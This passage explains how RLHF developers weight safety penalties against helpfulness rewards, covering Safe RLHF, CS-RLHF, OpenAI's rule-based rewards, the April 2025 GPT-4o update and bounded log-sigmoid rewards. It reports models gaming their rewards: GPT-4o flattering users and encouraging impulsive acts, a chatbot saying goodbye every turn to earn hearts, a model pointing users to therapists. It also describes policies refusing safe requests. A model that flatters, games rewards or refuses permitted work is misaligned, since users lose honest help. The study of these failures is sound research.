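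The offset matters even more. A constant added to every cost score cancels out under a fixed weight. Under a limit, adding 1 to every score is the same as lowering the threshold by 1, so λ rises until the policy meets the stricter limit. An adjusted multiplier therefore removes much of the dependence on scale but introduces a dependence on the offset.

The cost model's training may not fix the zero point accurately. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested a Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labeled responses. The model scored all 534 unsafe responses above zero, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. This pattern would appear if the scores were all too high, and a policy trained to bring their average down to zero would then have to be far more cautious than its developers intended. The model's accuracy was 58%, against the 84.5–95.6% that Dai and colleagues measured,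 so the two groups may have used different models or drawn the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

Pandit and colleagues blame the loss function, arguing that the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of responses, so the pressure to rank safe responses against each other eventually outweighs the safety labels. In their example, a very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and annotators consistently judge a second safe response to be slightly more harmful. With about five responses per prompt, the best-fitting cost for the second response rises to 0.1, on the unsafe side of zero.

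But this calculation counts each response's safety label only once. The published loss includes the safety labels of both responses in every comparison, so each label is counted as many times as its response is compared. With equal counts of labels and comparisons, the best-fitting cost of the second response is −0.45, which is still safe. The measured errors may be real, but this argument doesn't explain them.

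### What an average leaves open

A limit on the average cost allows harmful responses if enough safe ones offset them. Suppose safe responses have a cost of −5, harmful ones have a cost of 3, and the average must not exceed −3. A policy can then give harmful responses a quarter of the time and still meet the limit. If half of the training prompts are ordinary questions with no harmful answers, the policy can give harmful responses to half of the risky ones.

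The mix of prompts is therefore part of the safety setting. Adding easy prompts lowers the average cost, which lowers λ and weakens the penalty for harm on every prompt. Dai and colleagues changed the mix in each round, partly because the policy had learned to handle most of the earlier risky prompts. Without new risky prompts, the average cost would have stayed low.

A method's average safety cost can be far below the cost of its worst runs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the safety costs of several algorithms on Car Goal, a simulated robot navigation task. Under the ordinary Lagrangian method, the mean cost was about 17, but the worst 1% of runs had costs of 64 or more. The paper's own method, which aims to satisfy the limit in practically every run, had a mean cost of 0.22 and a 99th percentile of zero. Its average task reward was slightly lower, at 2.81 against 2.91.

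### Oscillation and a correction for scale

An adjusted λ can also overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes this to the usual update rule, which adds up past violations. λ therefore keeps rising as long as the cost is above its limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly. By the time the policy meets the limit, λ is too large and the policy becomes overcautious. λ then falls until the cost climbs past the limit again. In most of the paper's simulated robot tasks, the cost either oscillated this way or overshot and settled slowly.

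Engineers know this behavior from industrial controllers, and Stooke and colleagues borrowed the standard remedy, *PID control*. It computes λ from three quantities:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running sum of past excesses, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The developer sets the constants K_P, K_I and K_D. With only the I term, the formula is the usual rule. The Δ term raises the penalty weight as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the excess shrinks. The ∂ term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

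In the experiments, the Δ term damped most of the oscillations and kept rewards high. A much larger K_I also removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robots learned less. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning, so the advantage may depend on the task or implementation.

PID control alone doesn't solve the scale problem. If a developer multiplies all rewards by 10, the right λ is also 10 times larger, and so are the right starting value and all three constants. Stooke and colleagues therefore multiply the cost's contribution to each update by

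(length of the reward gradient)/(length of the cost gradient).

A gradient gives the direction and size of the parameter change for one objective. With this correction, λ = 1 always means that reward and cost influence the policy equally, whatever their units. The researchers tested it by multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three runs were nearly identical with the correction but developed very differently without it.

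The correction acts directly on the effective weight and adapts when the balance between the two scores shifts during training. However, the controller still receives Δ in units of cost, so doubling the cost and its limit makes λ react twice as strongly. An error in the offset also remains unchanged. When almost all responses are equally safe, the cost gradient is close to zero, so the ratio becomes very large and could amplify noise. Safe RLHF uses the division by 1 + λ from this work, but not PID control or the gradient correction.

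### When a fixed penalty is large enough

A developer who wants to rule out harm, rather than trade it against helpfulness, may not need an exact penalty weight. Any penalty is enough if it is larger than the most reward the policy could gain by being unsafe. If the rewards have a known range, the developer can calculate that maximum gain.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) does so for robots that act step by step. The reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. An unsafe action leads to a failure, such as a fall, within H steps. After the failure, the robot receives −C at every step.

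At best, an unsafe action brings the maximum reward for H steps and then the penalty, which is worth (r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H)/(1 − γ) in total. At worst, a safe action brings the minimum reward forever, worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, γ^H is 0.904, so any C above 0.106 is enough. C can be this small because the robot receives the penalty at every step from the moment of failure, for a discounted total of 10.6.

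This bound also depends on the scale and offset of the rewards. If they range from 0 to 10, C must exceed 1.06. If they range from −1 to 0, C must exceed 1.106, because the penalty has to be worse than the worst ordinary reward. Thomas and colleagues estimate the range during training and recalculate C from it. In their tests, a larger C led to fewer failures but slower learning.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies a penalty that the agent receives only once, at the end of an episode. The penalty must exceed the reward range multiplied by the longest expected episode length and divided by the environment's *controllability*, a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. With rewards between 0 and 1, episodes of up to ten steps and a controllability of 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 20. The same reward range can therefore require very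 different penalties in different environments.

The case is simpler when a language model receives one score per response. If helpfulness scores lie between 0 and 1, subtracting more than 1 from every unsafe response's score ranks it below every safe response. Unsafe responses still keep some probability under a KL penalty. Subtracting 1.5 with a KL weight of β = 0.1 lowers the odds of an unsafe response against a safe one by a factor of at least e^5, or about 150.

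This reasoning requires bounded rewards and a reliable way to recognize unsafe responses. Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit, so no finite penalty is certain to be enough. Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer can specify exactly which states are unsafe, which is realistic when the unsafe state is a robot falling over. For text, a classifier has to identify unsafe responses, and a penalty large enough to rule out harm also rules out every safe response that the classifier flags by mistake.

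### CS-RLHF

Pandit and colleagues applied the idea of a sufficient penalty to language models in a method called CS-RLHF. It trains the policy to maximize

average R − λ·max(0, average c − d),

where λ is fixed and d is the threshold. Unlike the fixed weights in the Safe RLHF sweep, this penalty disappears once the average cost is below the threshold. In theory, a λ that is too large therefore does no harm, whereas a large fixed weight on the cost itself keeps pushing the policy to become safer.

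Pandit and colleagues prove that the average cost exceeds the threshold by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of the reward. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has an average reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, λ has to be twice as large. With λ = 20, which they used in training, and rewards of up to 10, the theorem allows an excess of 0.5. This guarantee is almost useless because their cost scores only range from 0 to 1. As in Safe RLHF, the guarantee also covers only the average cost.

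In practice, λ still needed tuning. With λ = 30, all responses had safe scores, but many became much less helpful. With λ between 3 and 10, many responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, remained unsafe. The loss of helpfulness at 30 contradicts the idea that any sufficiently large penalty works equally well. One possible reason is that CS-RLHF doesn't divide by 1 + λ, so a larger λ also makes the updates larger.

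The threshold is also unclear. The listed training settings are −0.4 and −0.5, but an average of scores between 0 and 1 can't be negative, so the penalty would never switch off and the method would be the same as using a fixed weight of 20. Elsewhere, Pandit and colleagues treat scores below 0.5 as safe. If the true threshold was 0.4 or 0.5, a batch in which 40% of responses have the worst possible score could still meet it.

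CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model. Pandit and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, without any comparisons. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained models with all four combinations and tested them on 200 prompts from the public JailbreakBench collection. Both people and the classifier WildGuard judged the responses.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe (people) | Safe and helpful (people) | Safe (WildGuard) |
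|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted λ | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed λ | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adjusted λ | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed λ | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The fixed penalty produced a larger share of safe responses than the adjusted one with both cost models, by 10.5 and 20.5 points. With 200 prompts, chance could account for several points of the smaller gap. The larger gap depends on how the researchers set up the adjusted λ. If they used a threshold of zero or −3, as in Safe RLHF, a cost model with scores between 0 and 1 could not meet it, and λ would rise throughout training. Changing only the cost model added 14 points, more than changing only the penalty.

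The differences were smaller on a broader set of 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF in 54% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. On XSTest, they found that CS-RLHF correctly answered 225 of the 250 safe questions and correctly refused 191 of the 200 unsafe ones, compared with 221 and 179 for Safe RLHF. CS-RLHF therefore made the model somewhat safer without adding needless refusals. Safe RLHF's 221 correct answers are surprising, because a cost model that puts nine out of ten safe responses on the unsafe side of zero should have produced a much more evasive policy.

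### Other successors

Chittepu and colleagues keep the Lagrange multiplier λ but calculate it only once. Their method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. It samples several responses to each prompt in a small calibration set and searches for the λ at which the expected cost equals the threshold. The model then generates several responses to each new prompt, and LARA returns the one with the highest R − λc.

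A simple search is enough because the expected cost never rises as λ increases. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β, so changing λ has little effect on the expected cost when responses to the same prompt have similar costs.

For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the search gave λ = 0.6. Without a penalty the responses were highly harmful, and λ = 2 reduced helpfulness while adding little safety. Safe RLHF still achieved the best balance of all the methods tested, so calibrating the weight in advance saves computation but doesn't improve the results. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on comparisons alone, which leaves its zero point arbitrary, so the threshold applies only to that particular model.

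Chittepu and colleagues describe two methods from their group that replace the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the policy is safe. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, since an average can miss rare but severe failures.

In *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the Safe RLHF group extended its method to models that also process images. They found training highly unstable in this setting and added a "budget bound" to steady it. They report improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. Their annotators also graded harm as minor, moderate or severe, because people looking at the same image often disagreed about a simple safe-or-unsafe label.

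## Adding a reward to an existing one: OpenAI's rule-based rewards and the GPT-4o update

A developer with a working reward model often wants to correct one behavior without training a new one. The simplest way is to add a second reward, and the result depends on how large its scores are relative to the existing ones. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a safety reward that they scaled to fit the existing reward model. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on user ratings while updating GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

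### Propositions, grader and features

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, none of which involved unsafe requests. Its scores did not distinguish good refusals from harmful answers on prompts that call for a refusal. The researchers wanted the reward to reflect that distinction without collecting new human comparisons every time OpenAI changed its safety policy.

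OpenAI's example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns each prompt one of three response types. A *hard refusal* is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A *soft refusal*, used for conversations about self-harm, acknowledges the user's emotional state and declines to give methods. The third type, *compliance*, applies to all other prompts, including borderline ones such as a request to classify a hateful text.

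The researchers then broke the policy down into 21 *propositions*, yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "it contains a short apology", "it judges the user" or "it contains disallowed content". A second language model, the *grader*, reads the prompt and response and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes", between 0 and 1, is called a *feature*. Five more features give the probability that the response belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. Each response type uses its own selection of 18 to 23 features.

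The questions are narrow because language models answer them more accurately than a broad question about whether a response follows a long policy. The researchers labeled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions. On average, the largest grader matched these labels 93.6% of the time, while the smallest matched them only 43.8% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

### Fitting the weights to the total

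The rule-based reward is a weighted sum of the features, added to the existing reward model's score:

R_tot = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i

R_rm is the reward model's score, φ_i is a feature and w_i its weight. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues needed responses with a known ranking. They had a model without safety training write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones (judgmental or illogical, for instance) and one response with the disallowed content. For every pair in which response a ranks above response b, the loss is

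max(0, 1 + R_tot(b) − R_tot(a)).

The loss is zero once the better response's total reward exceeds the worse one's by at least 1. Training changes only the weights, but the loss depends on the total reward, so the weights have to compensate for the reward model's errors.

Suppose the reward model gives a harmful answer 3 points and a refusal 1, and a single feature with weight w is 1 for the refusal and 0 for the harmful answer. The loss is max(0, 3 − w), which reaches zero at w = 3, where the refusal totals 4 and the harmful answer 3. If the researchers had fitted the added part alone, w = 1 would have satisfied the same margin, but the harmful answer would still have had the higher total, 3 to 2.

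The fitted safety weight is therefore in the reward model's units. If a new reward model ranks responses identically but doubles every score, the harmful answer gets 6 and the refusal 2. The old weight of 3 raises the refusal only to 5, so training favors the harmful answer. Refitting gives w = 5. If the new model halves the scores instead, the old weight is larger than necessary, and refitting lowers it to 2.

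The fitted weights (2, 3 and 5) don't grow in proportion to the scale because the required lead stays at 1. The more widely a reward model's scores spread, the smaller a lead of 1 is by comparison, so the method removes most, but not all, of the dependence on scale. The offset causes no problems because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

In the example, any weight above 3 also has zero loss, so the loss alone doesn't prevent an excessive safety reward. Mu and colleagues therefore used *weight decay*, which pulls the weights toward zero, and chose the strongest decay that didn't increase ranking errors on held-out prompts. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the aim is to enforce the safety preferences without changing the total reward more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide qualities like writing style.

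Refitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough for a low error rate. Developers can also check the total reward before any reinforcement learning by counting how often a flawed response outscores the ideal one. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.51% for soft refusals and 1.52% for compliance. However, the check covers only the synthetic responses, and the policy may produce different ones.

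### Hand-set weights and different reward models

For comparison, Mu and colleagues set weights by hand. They gave ideal responses a weight of 1, acceptable responses with minor style flaws 1/3, unacceptable and illogical ones −1/3, and disallowed content −1. In another run they multiplied all these weights by 10. They also added the fitted reward to two other reward models, one trained with new human safety data and one with outdated safety data.

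The table shows the results for a mid-sized policy. The headings for safety and needless refusals appear to be swapped in the paper's list of these figures, so the columns here are labeled to match its text and its other results.

| Reward used in training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
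| Helpful-only + hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Helpful-only + hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Helpful-only + fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Human safety data + fitted weights | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Outdated safety data | 80.1% | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Outdated safety data + fitted weights | 90.8% | 97.9% | 75.2% |

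Multiplying the hand-set weights by 10 made the model 2.4 points safer and 2.6 points more likely to refuse a safe request, though the increase in refusals is small enough to be chance. The style of refusals changed far more, probably because the original weights already scored an ideal refusal 2 points above a harmful answer, which was enough to outweigh the reward model on most prompts. They scored it only 2/3 of a point above a slightly flawed refusal, and the reward model's scores for other qualities could easily outweigh that.

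One multiplier for the whole safety reward therefore can't suit both distinctions. The fitted weights achieved good style with fewer needless refusals than either hand-set version, but were slightly less safe. They also had the advantage of using the individual propositions as well as the five classes.

The same rules corrected reward models with opposite faults. Adding them to the permissive helpful-only model raised safety by 9.6 points and lowered compliance with safe requests by 1.9 points. Adding them to the over-cautious model trained on human safety data raised compliance by 16.4 points and lowered safety by 3.1 points. For the outdated data, Mu and colleagues describe the main gain as a 10-point drop in needless refusals, but if the columns are read as above, it was a gain in safety.

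The table shows the human-data model after a repair. The first policy trained on the original version refused every safe request in the test set, although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. Only a third of the examples for safe prompts included a badly rated refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model therefore scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues fixed this by adding stock refusals as bad examples for every safe prompt. The rule-based reward avoids the problem because it directly lowers the score of any needless refusal the policy produces.

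### Results for the large model

The main comparison used a policy of about GPT-4's size. Researchers on the team judged answers to 283 prompts that called for compliance and 70 that called for a hard refusal, without knowing which model had written each answer. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it is high only if both are.

| Policy trained with | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
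|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only data | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The advantage over human safety data is well beyond the margin of error, but the 1.3-point advantage over the helpful-only model is not, since each score has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8. A model without any safety training still got a high F1 score, which suggests that the test was too easy because most of the prompts were safe.

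The models differed more clearly on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The helpful-only model avoided disallowed content in 69.3% of its responses, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with the rule-based reward and 99.8% for the one trained with human safety data. This measure used the same grader propositions as the training reward, but Llama Guard 2, an outside classifier from Meta, ranked the models in the same order. On 198 safe questions from XSTest, the rule-based model refused far less often than the human-data model (0.5% compared with 4.5%).

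The reward produced only part of the safety gain, because Mu and colleagues also used the ideal synthetic responses for supervised fine-tuning. For the mid-sized policy, fine-tuning alone raised safety from 84.9% to 89.2%, and adding the reward raised it to 94.5%. Using the reward without this fine-tuning gave 95.8% safety but lowered compliance with safe requests to 88.8%.

### Grader size and the mix of prompts

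Larger graders reduced needless refusals but left safety about the same. With the smallest grader, the fitted total misranked 33% of comparisons on prompts that called for compliance but only 5% on prompts that called for a hard refusal. This gap suggests that even a weak grader can teach a policy to refuse, but that a stronger one is needed to teach it when to comply.

Training on more safety prompts made the policy safer and slightly increased needless refusals. Raising the ratio of prompts that call for refusal to prompts that call for compliance also made the policy safer, but it increased needless refusals more clearly. As in Safe RLHF, the mix of prompts remains a safety setting even when the weights have been fitted carefully. But when Mu and colleagues included about as many self-harm prompts as compliance prompts, instead of a quarter as many, soft refusals improved and the other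 safety measures didn't get worse.

OpenAI also tried dropping the helpfulness score on all safety-relevant prompts, leaving only the rules. Safety hardly changed, at 94.1%, but compliance with safe requests fell from 93.7% to 91.3%. The helpfulness score was probably still discouraging some needless refusals.

A fitted weight is valid only for the total reward it was fitted to. In the earlier example, the refusal leads by 1 when w = 3. If a developer adds a third reward that favors the harmful answer by 2, the harmful answer then leads by 1, even though the reward model and the rules haven't changed. Developers therefore need to refit the safety weights whenever they add a reward or replace the reward model.

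### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version showed *sycophancy*, a tendency to please users too much. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the harm and began restoring an earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

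OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

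### How an added reward dilutes the first

The correlation formula for summed rewards shows how this weakening could happen even if nobody lowered the primary reward's weight. If the new reward is independent of the primary one and has k times its spread, the primary reward's correlation with the total is 1/√(1 + k²). The last column below instead assumes a correlation of −0.3 between the two rewards, which might occur on prompts where the answer people like is often not the best one.

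| Spread of the new reward, relative to the primary reward | Correlation of the primary reward with the total, if independent | The same, if the rewards correlate at −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No new reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The effects of small additions also accumulate. Adding one independent reward with half the primary reward's spread leaves the correlation between the combined and primary rewards at 0.89, which may look harmless in a separate test. Adding four such rewards lowers it to 0.71. This example illustrates the general effect but doesn't reconstruct the GPT-4o update, because only one of the changes OpenAI named was a new reward.

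If the algorithm standardizes the total, each point of the primary reward also counts for less in the advantage. For independent rewards, its value is multiplied by the same factors, 0.89, 0.71 and 0.45. In a raw sum, a point of the primary reward keeps its full value, but the new reward can outweigh it. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, the primary reward favors the frank answer by 1, and β = 1. The best policy is then frank 73% of the time. Adding a ratings reward that favors the flattering answer by 0.5, 1 or 2 lowers this to 62%, 50% or 27%, respectively.

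OpenAI published no weights, spreads or other scales for any of its rewards, so attributing the incident to reward scale is an inference. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that teams examining the update found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, which gives the inference some support. "Too much weight" could mean a large coefficient, a wide spread of scores or a large share of the training data.

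The version that OpenAI restored dated from March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, counted it among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The new reward therefore can't have been the only cause, unless the March version was already trained on ratings in some form. That is possible, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published just after the rollback, describes ratings as a regular part of how the company shapes its models.

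### A similar reward with published weights

Meta tested a reward for user approval at different weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart emoji, which users do for about one response in a thousand. They fine-tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

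| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by a similar amount at both weights. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the model that predicts their reactions sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering its training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

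The new reward made the chatbot more cheerful but also more likely to end conversations. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At a weight of 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye in every turn, particularly when the user's message was unclear. At 0.1, goodbyes became more common but not repetitive. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

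The dilution probably had little to do with the spread of the scores. Each reward had its own set of prompts, and training kept the best of four responses to each prompt, which depends mainly on how the scores rank the responses. But adding the new weight reduced helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 64% and then to 54%. Han and colleagues similarly attribute the loss to a fixed optimization budget, part of which went to the new reward. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would make helpfulness a constraint instead of one term in a trade-off.

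### How the GPT-4o problem passed review

Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested its capabilities, safety and general behavior, and the results looked good. None of the tests that could decide a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, whereas the updated model was too agreeable with ordinary users.

OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which gives two versions to different people and compares their ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The users liked the new version, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were more likely to return to it daily. This was weak evidence of quality, because training had rewarded the model for the same kind of approval that the test measured. Meta's version with the repeated goodbyes would also have won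 a test based on heart reactions.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early testing phase for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes.

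These measures make OpenAI more likely to notice badly balanced rewards, but they don't set the balance. OpenAI also changed the training for its next main model, GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In tests on fixed conversations, the latest GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, and GPT-5's standard model had a score of 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

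The two models differ in many other ways, including how OpenAI rewards safe answers, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement. With a direct penalty, controlling sycophancy no longer depends on a general reward that other signals can dilute. But the penalty is also just one reward in the sum, and OpenAI hasn't published its weight either.

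## Bounded scores: log-sigmoid rewards and OpenAI's safe-completion reward

Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit, so a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh any fixed safety penalty. If harmful answers lose 5 points, a harmful answer that leads by 6 on helpfulness still scores 1 point higher overall. Such a lead is plausible when a detailed answer is compared with a bare refusal, since a gap of 5 already means that 99.3% of judges prefer the higher-scoring response. Training also keeps raising the scores, so a penalty that is large enough at the start may be too small later.

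Bounding the helpfulness score limits how much reward a response can gain by being harmful. Many bounded rewards also flatten as they approach the maximum, so improving an already good response adds little reward. Researchers have mainly built bounded rewards either by transforming each score before adding the scores together or by multiplying scores that lie between 0 and 1.

### Deriving the log-sigmoid reward

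Wang and colleagues start from a goal: the trained model should give the responses that the starting model would give if it gave only good ones. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's original probability by the probability that it is good. With an exponent to control the strength of the effect, the target is

π ∝ π_ref · P(good)^(1/β).

This matches the best policy under a KL penalty, π ∝ π_ref · exp(u/β), if the reward is u = ln P(good).

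Wang and colleagues call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), so the reward becomes

u = ln σ(r − r_ref).

Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary offset.

Far below the reference, the log-sigmoid reward rises almost one for one with the raw score. Raising the raw score from −1 to 0 relative to the reference adds 0.62 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds 0.03. The reward is −0.69 at the reference and never exceeds zero, so no response can gain more than 0.69 over the reference response. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the better one's probability to the other's by about 10. Training on the transformed reward raises that ratio by only about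 1%.

Adding two such rewards is the same as taking the logarithm of a product:

ln σ(a) + ln σ(b) = ln(σ(a) · σ(b)).

The product is the probability that a response is both helpful and harmless, if the two judgments are independent. In the earlier example of two responses with equal summed log-odds, the product is 0.81 for the balanced response (90% on both properties) and 0.45 for the uneven one (99% and 45%). With β = 1, training on the transformed sum multiplies the ratio of the balanced response's probability to the uneven one's by 1.8.

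The transformation limits how much harm helpfulness can offset. A response that matches both references has a total of −1.39. Any response whose harmlessness is more than 1.1 points below the reference scores lower, however helpful it is.

This protection disappears when no response can be both helpful and harmless, as with a plainly harmful request. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, so a useless refusal also loses many points. Suppose a refusal matches the harmlessness reference but scores 4 points below the helpfulness reference, for a total of −4.71. A harmful answer that scores 1 point above the helpfulness reference and 4 below the harmlessness reference totals −4.33, so training favors the harmful answer.

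### The reference score as a weight

Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference when they trained for harmlessness alone. For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses. When they trained on both rewards together, they used a lower reference because meeting both goals is harder.

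They added the transformed rewards without weights, but noted that the references play a similar role. A reward with a lower reference flattens sooner, so training concentrates more on the other reward. They used the best weights for an ordinary sum as a guide for setting the references. When equal weights had worked best, they set both references to the starting model's median, and when a helpfulness weight of 0.6 had worked best, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

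The slope of the curve shows how much the choice of reference matters. For a response at the reference, the reward rises at a rate of 0.5 per raw point. If the developer lowers the safety reference by 2 points, the same response is then 2 points above it and the rate falls to 0.12, as if the developer had cut the safety weight by about three quarters.

The reward model's scale still matters, because doubling each safety score's distance from the reference roughly doubles the penalty for responses that score far below it.

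### Helpfulness and harmlessness together

Wang and colleagues tested the transformed sum on public data from Anthropic, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of the data to train two small reward models. For the policy, they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO at several KL penalty strengths. They also tried *best-of-k sampling*, which leaves the model unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of k responses, with k up to 191.

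The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores. The researchers tried nine helpfulness weights between 0.1 and 0.9 and reported the best results. A response counted as a win only if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The transformed sum had a higher win rate with both methods. The advantage was clear even in best-of-k sampling and in PPO runs that stayed close to the starting model, where there is little opportunity to exploit the reward models. Wang and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to the requirement to do well on both rewards. In PPO runs that moved further from the starting model, the baseline got worse and the difference became much larger.

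In separate runs with one reward, a model trained on raw harmlessness scores exploited the reward by often telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The transformed reward made such answers less common. The researchers also tested each part of the transformation separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, as expected for an offset, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero performed worse than the raw score.

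The comparison favors the transformed sum because its definition of a win, beating a reference on both objectives, is close to what that sum rewards. The larger judge was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. In the combined experiment, the PPO prompts came only from the helpfulness data, so the results provide little evidence about requests that a model should refuse.

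### A curve from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, base their transformation on the economic idea that an extra loaf of bread is worth less to someone who already has plenty. In the version they chose, a score r with threshold τ becomes

ln(r − τ + 1) above the threshold, and m(r − τ) below it.

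The slope m sets how heavily low scores count. The logarithm has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. With τ = 0, raising r from 0 to 10 increases it by only 2.4. A search over several settings selected τ = 0 and m = 2.

The researchers applied this curve only to harmlessness and left helpfulness unbounded, so a high enough helpfulness score could still offset any harm. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model this way and had a language model compare its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the model trained with the curve won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

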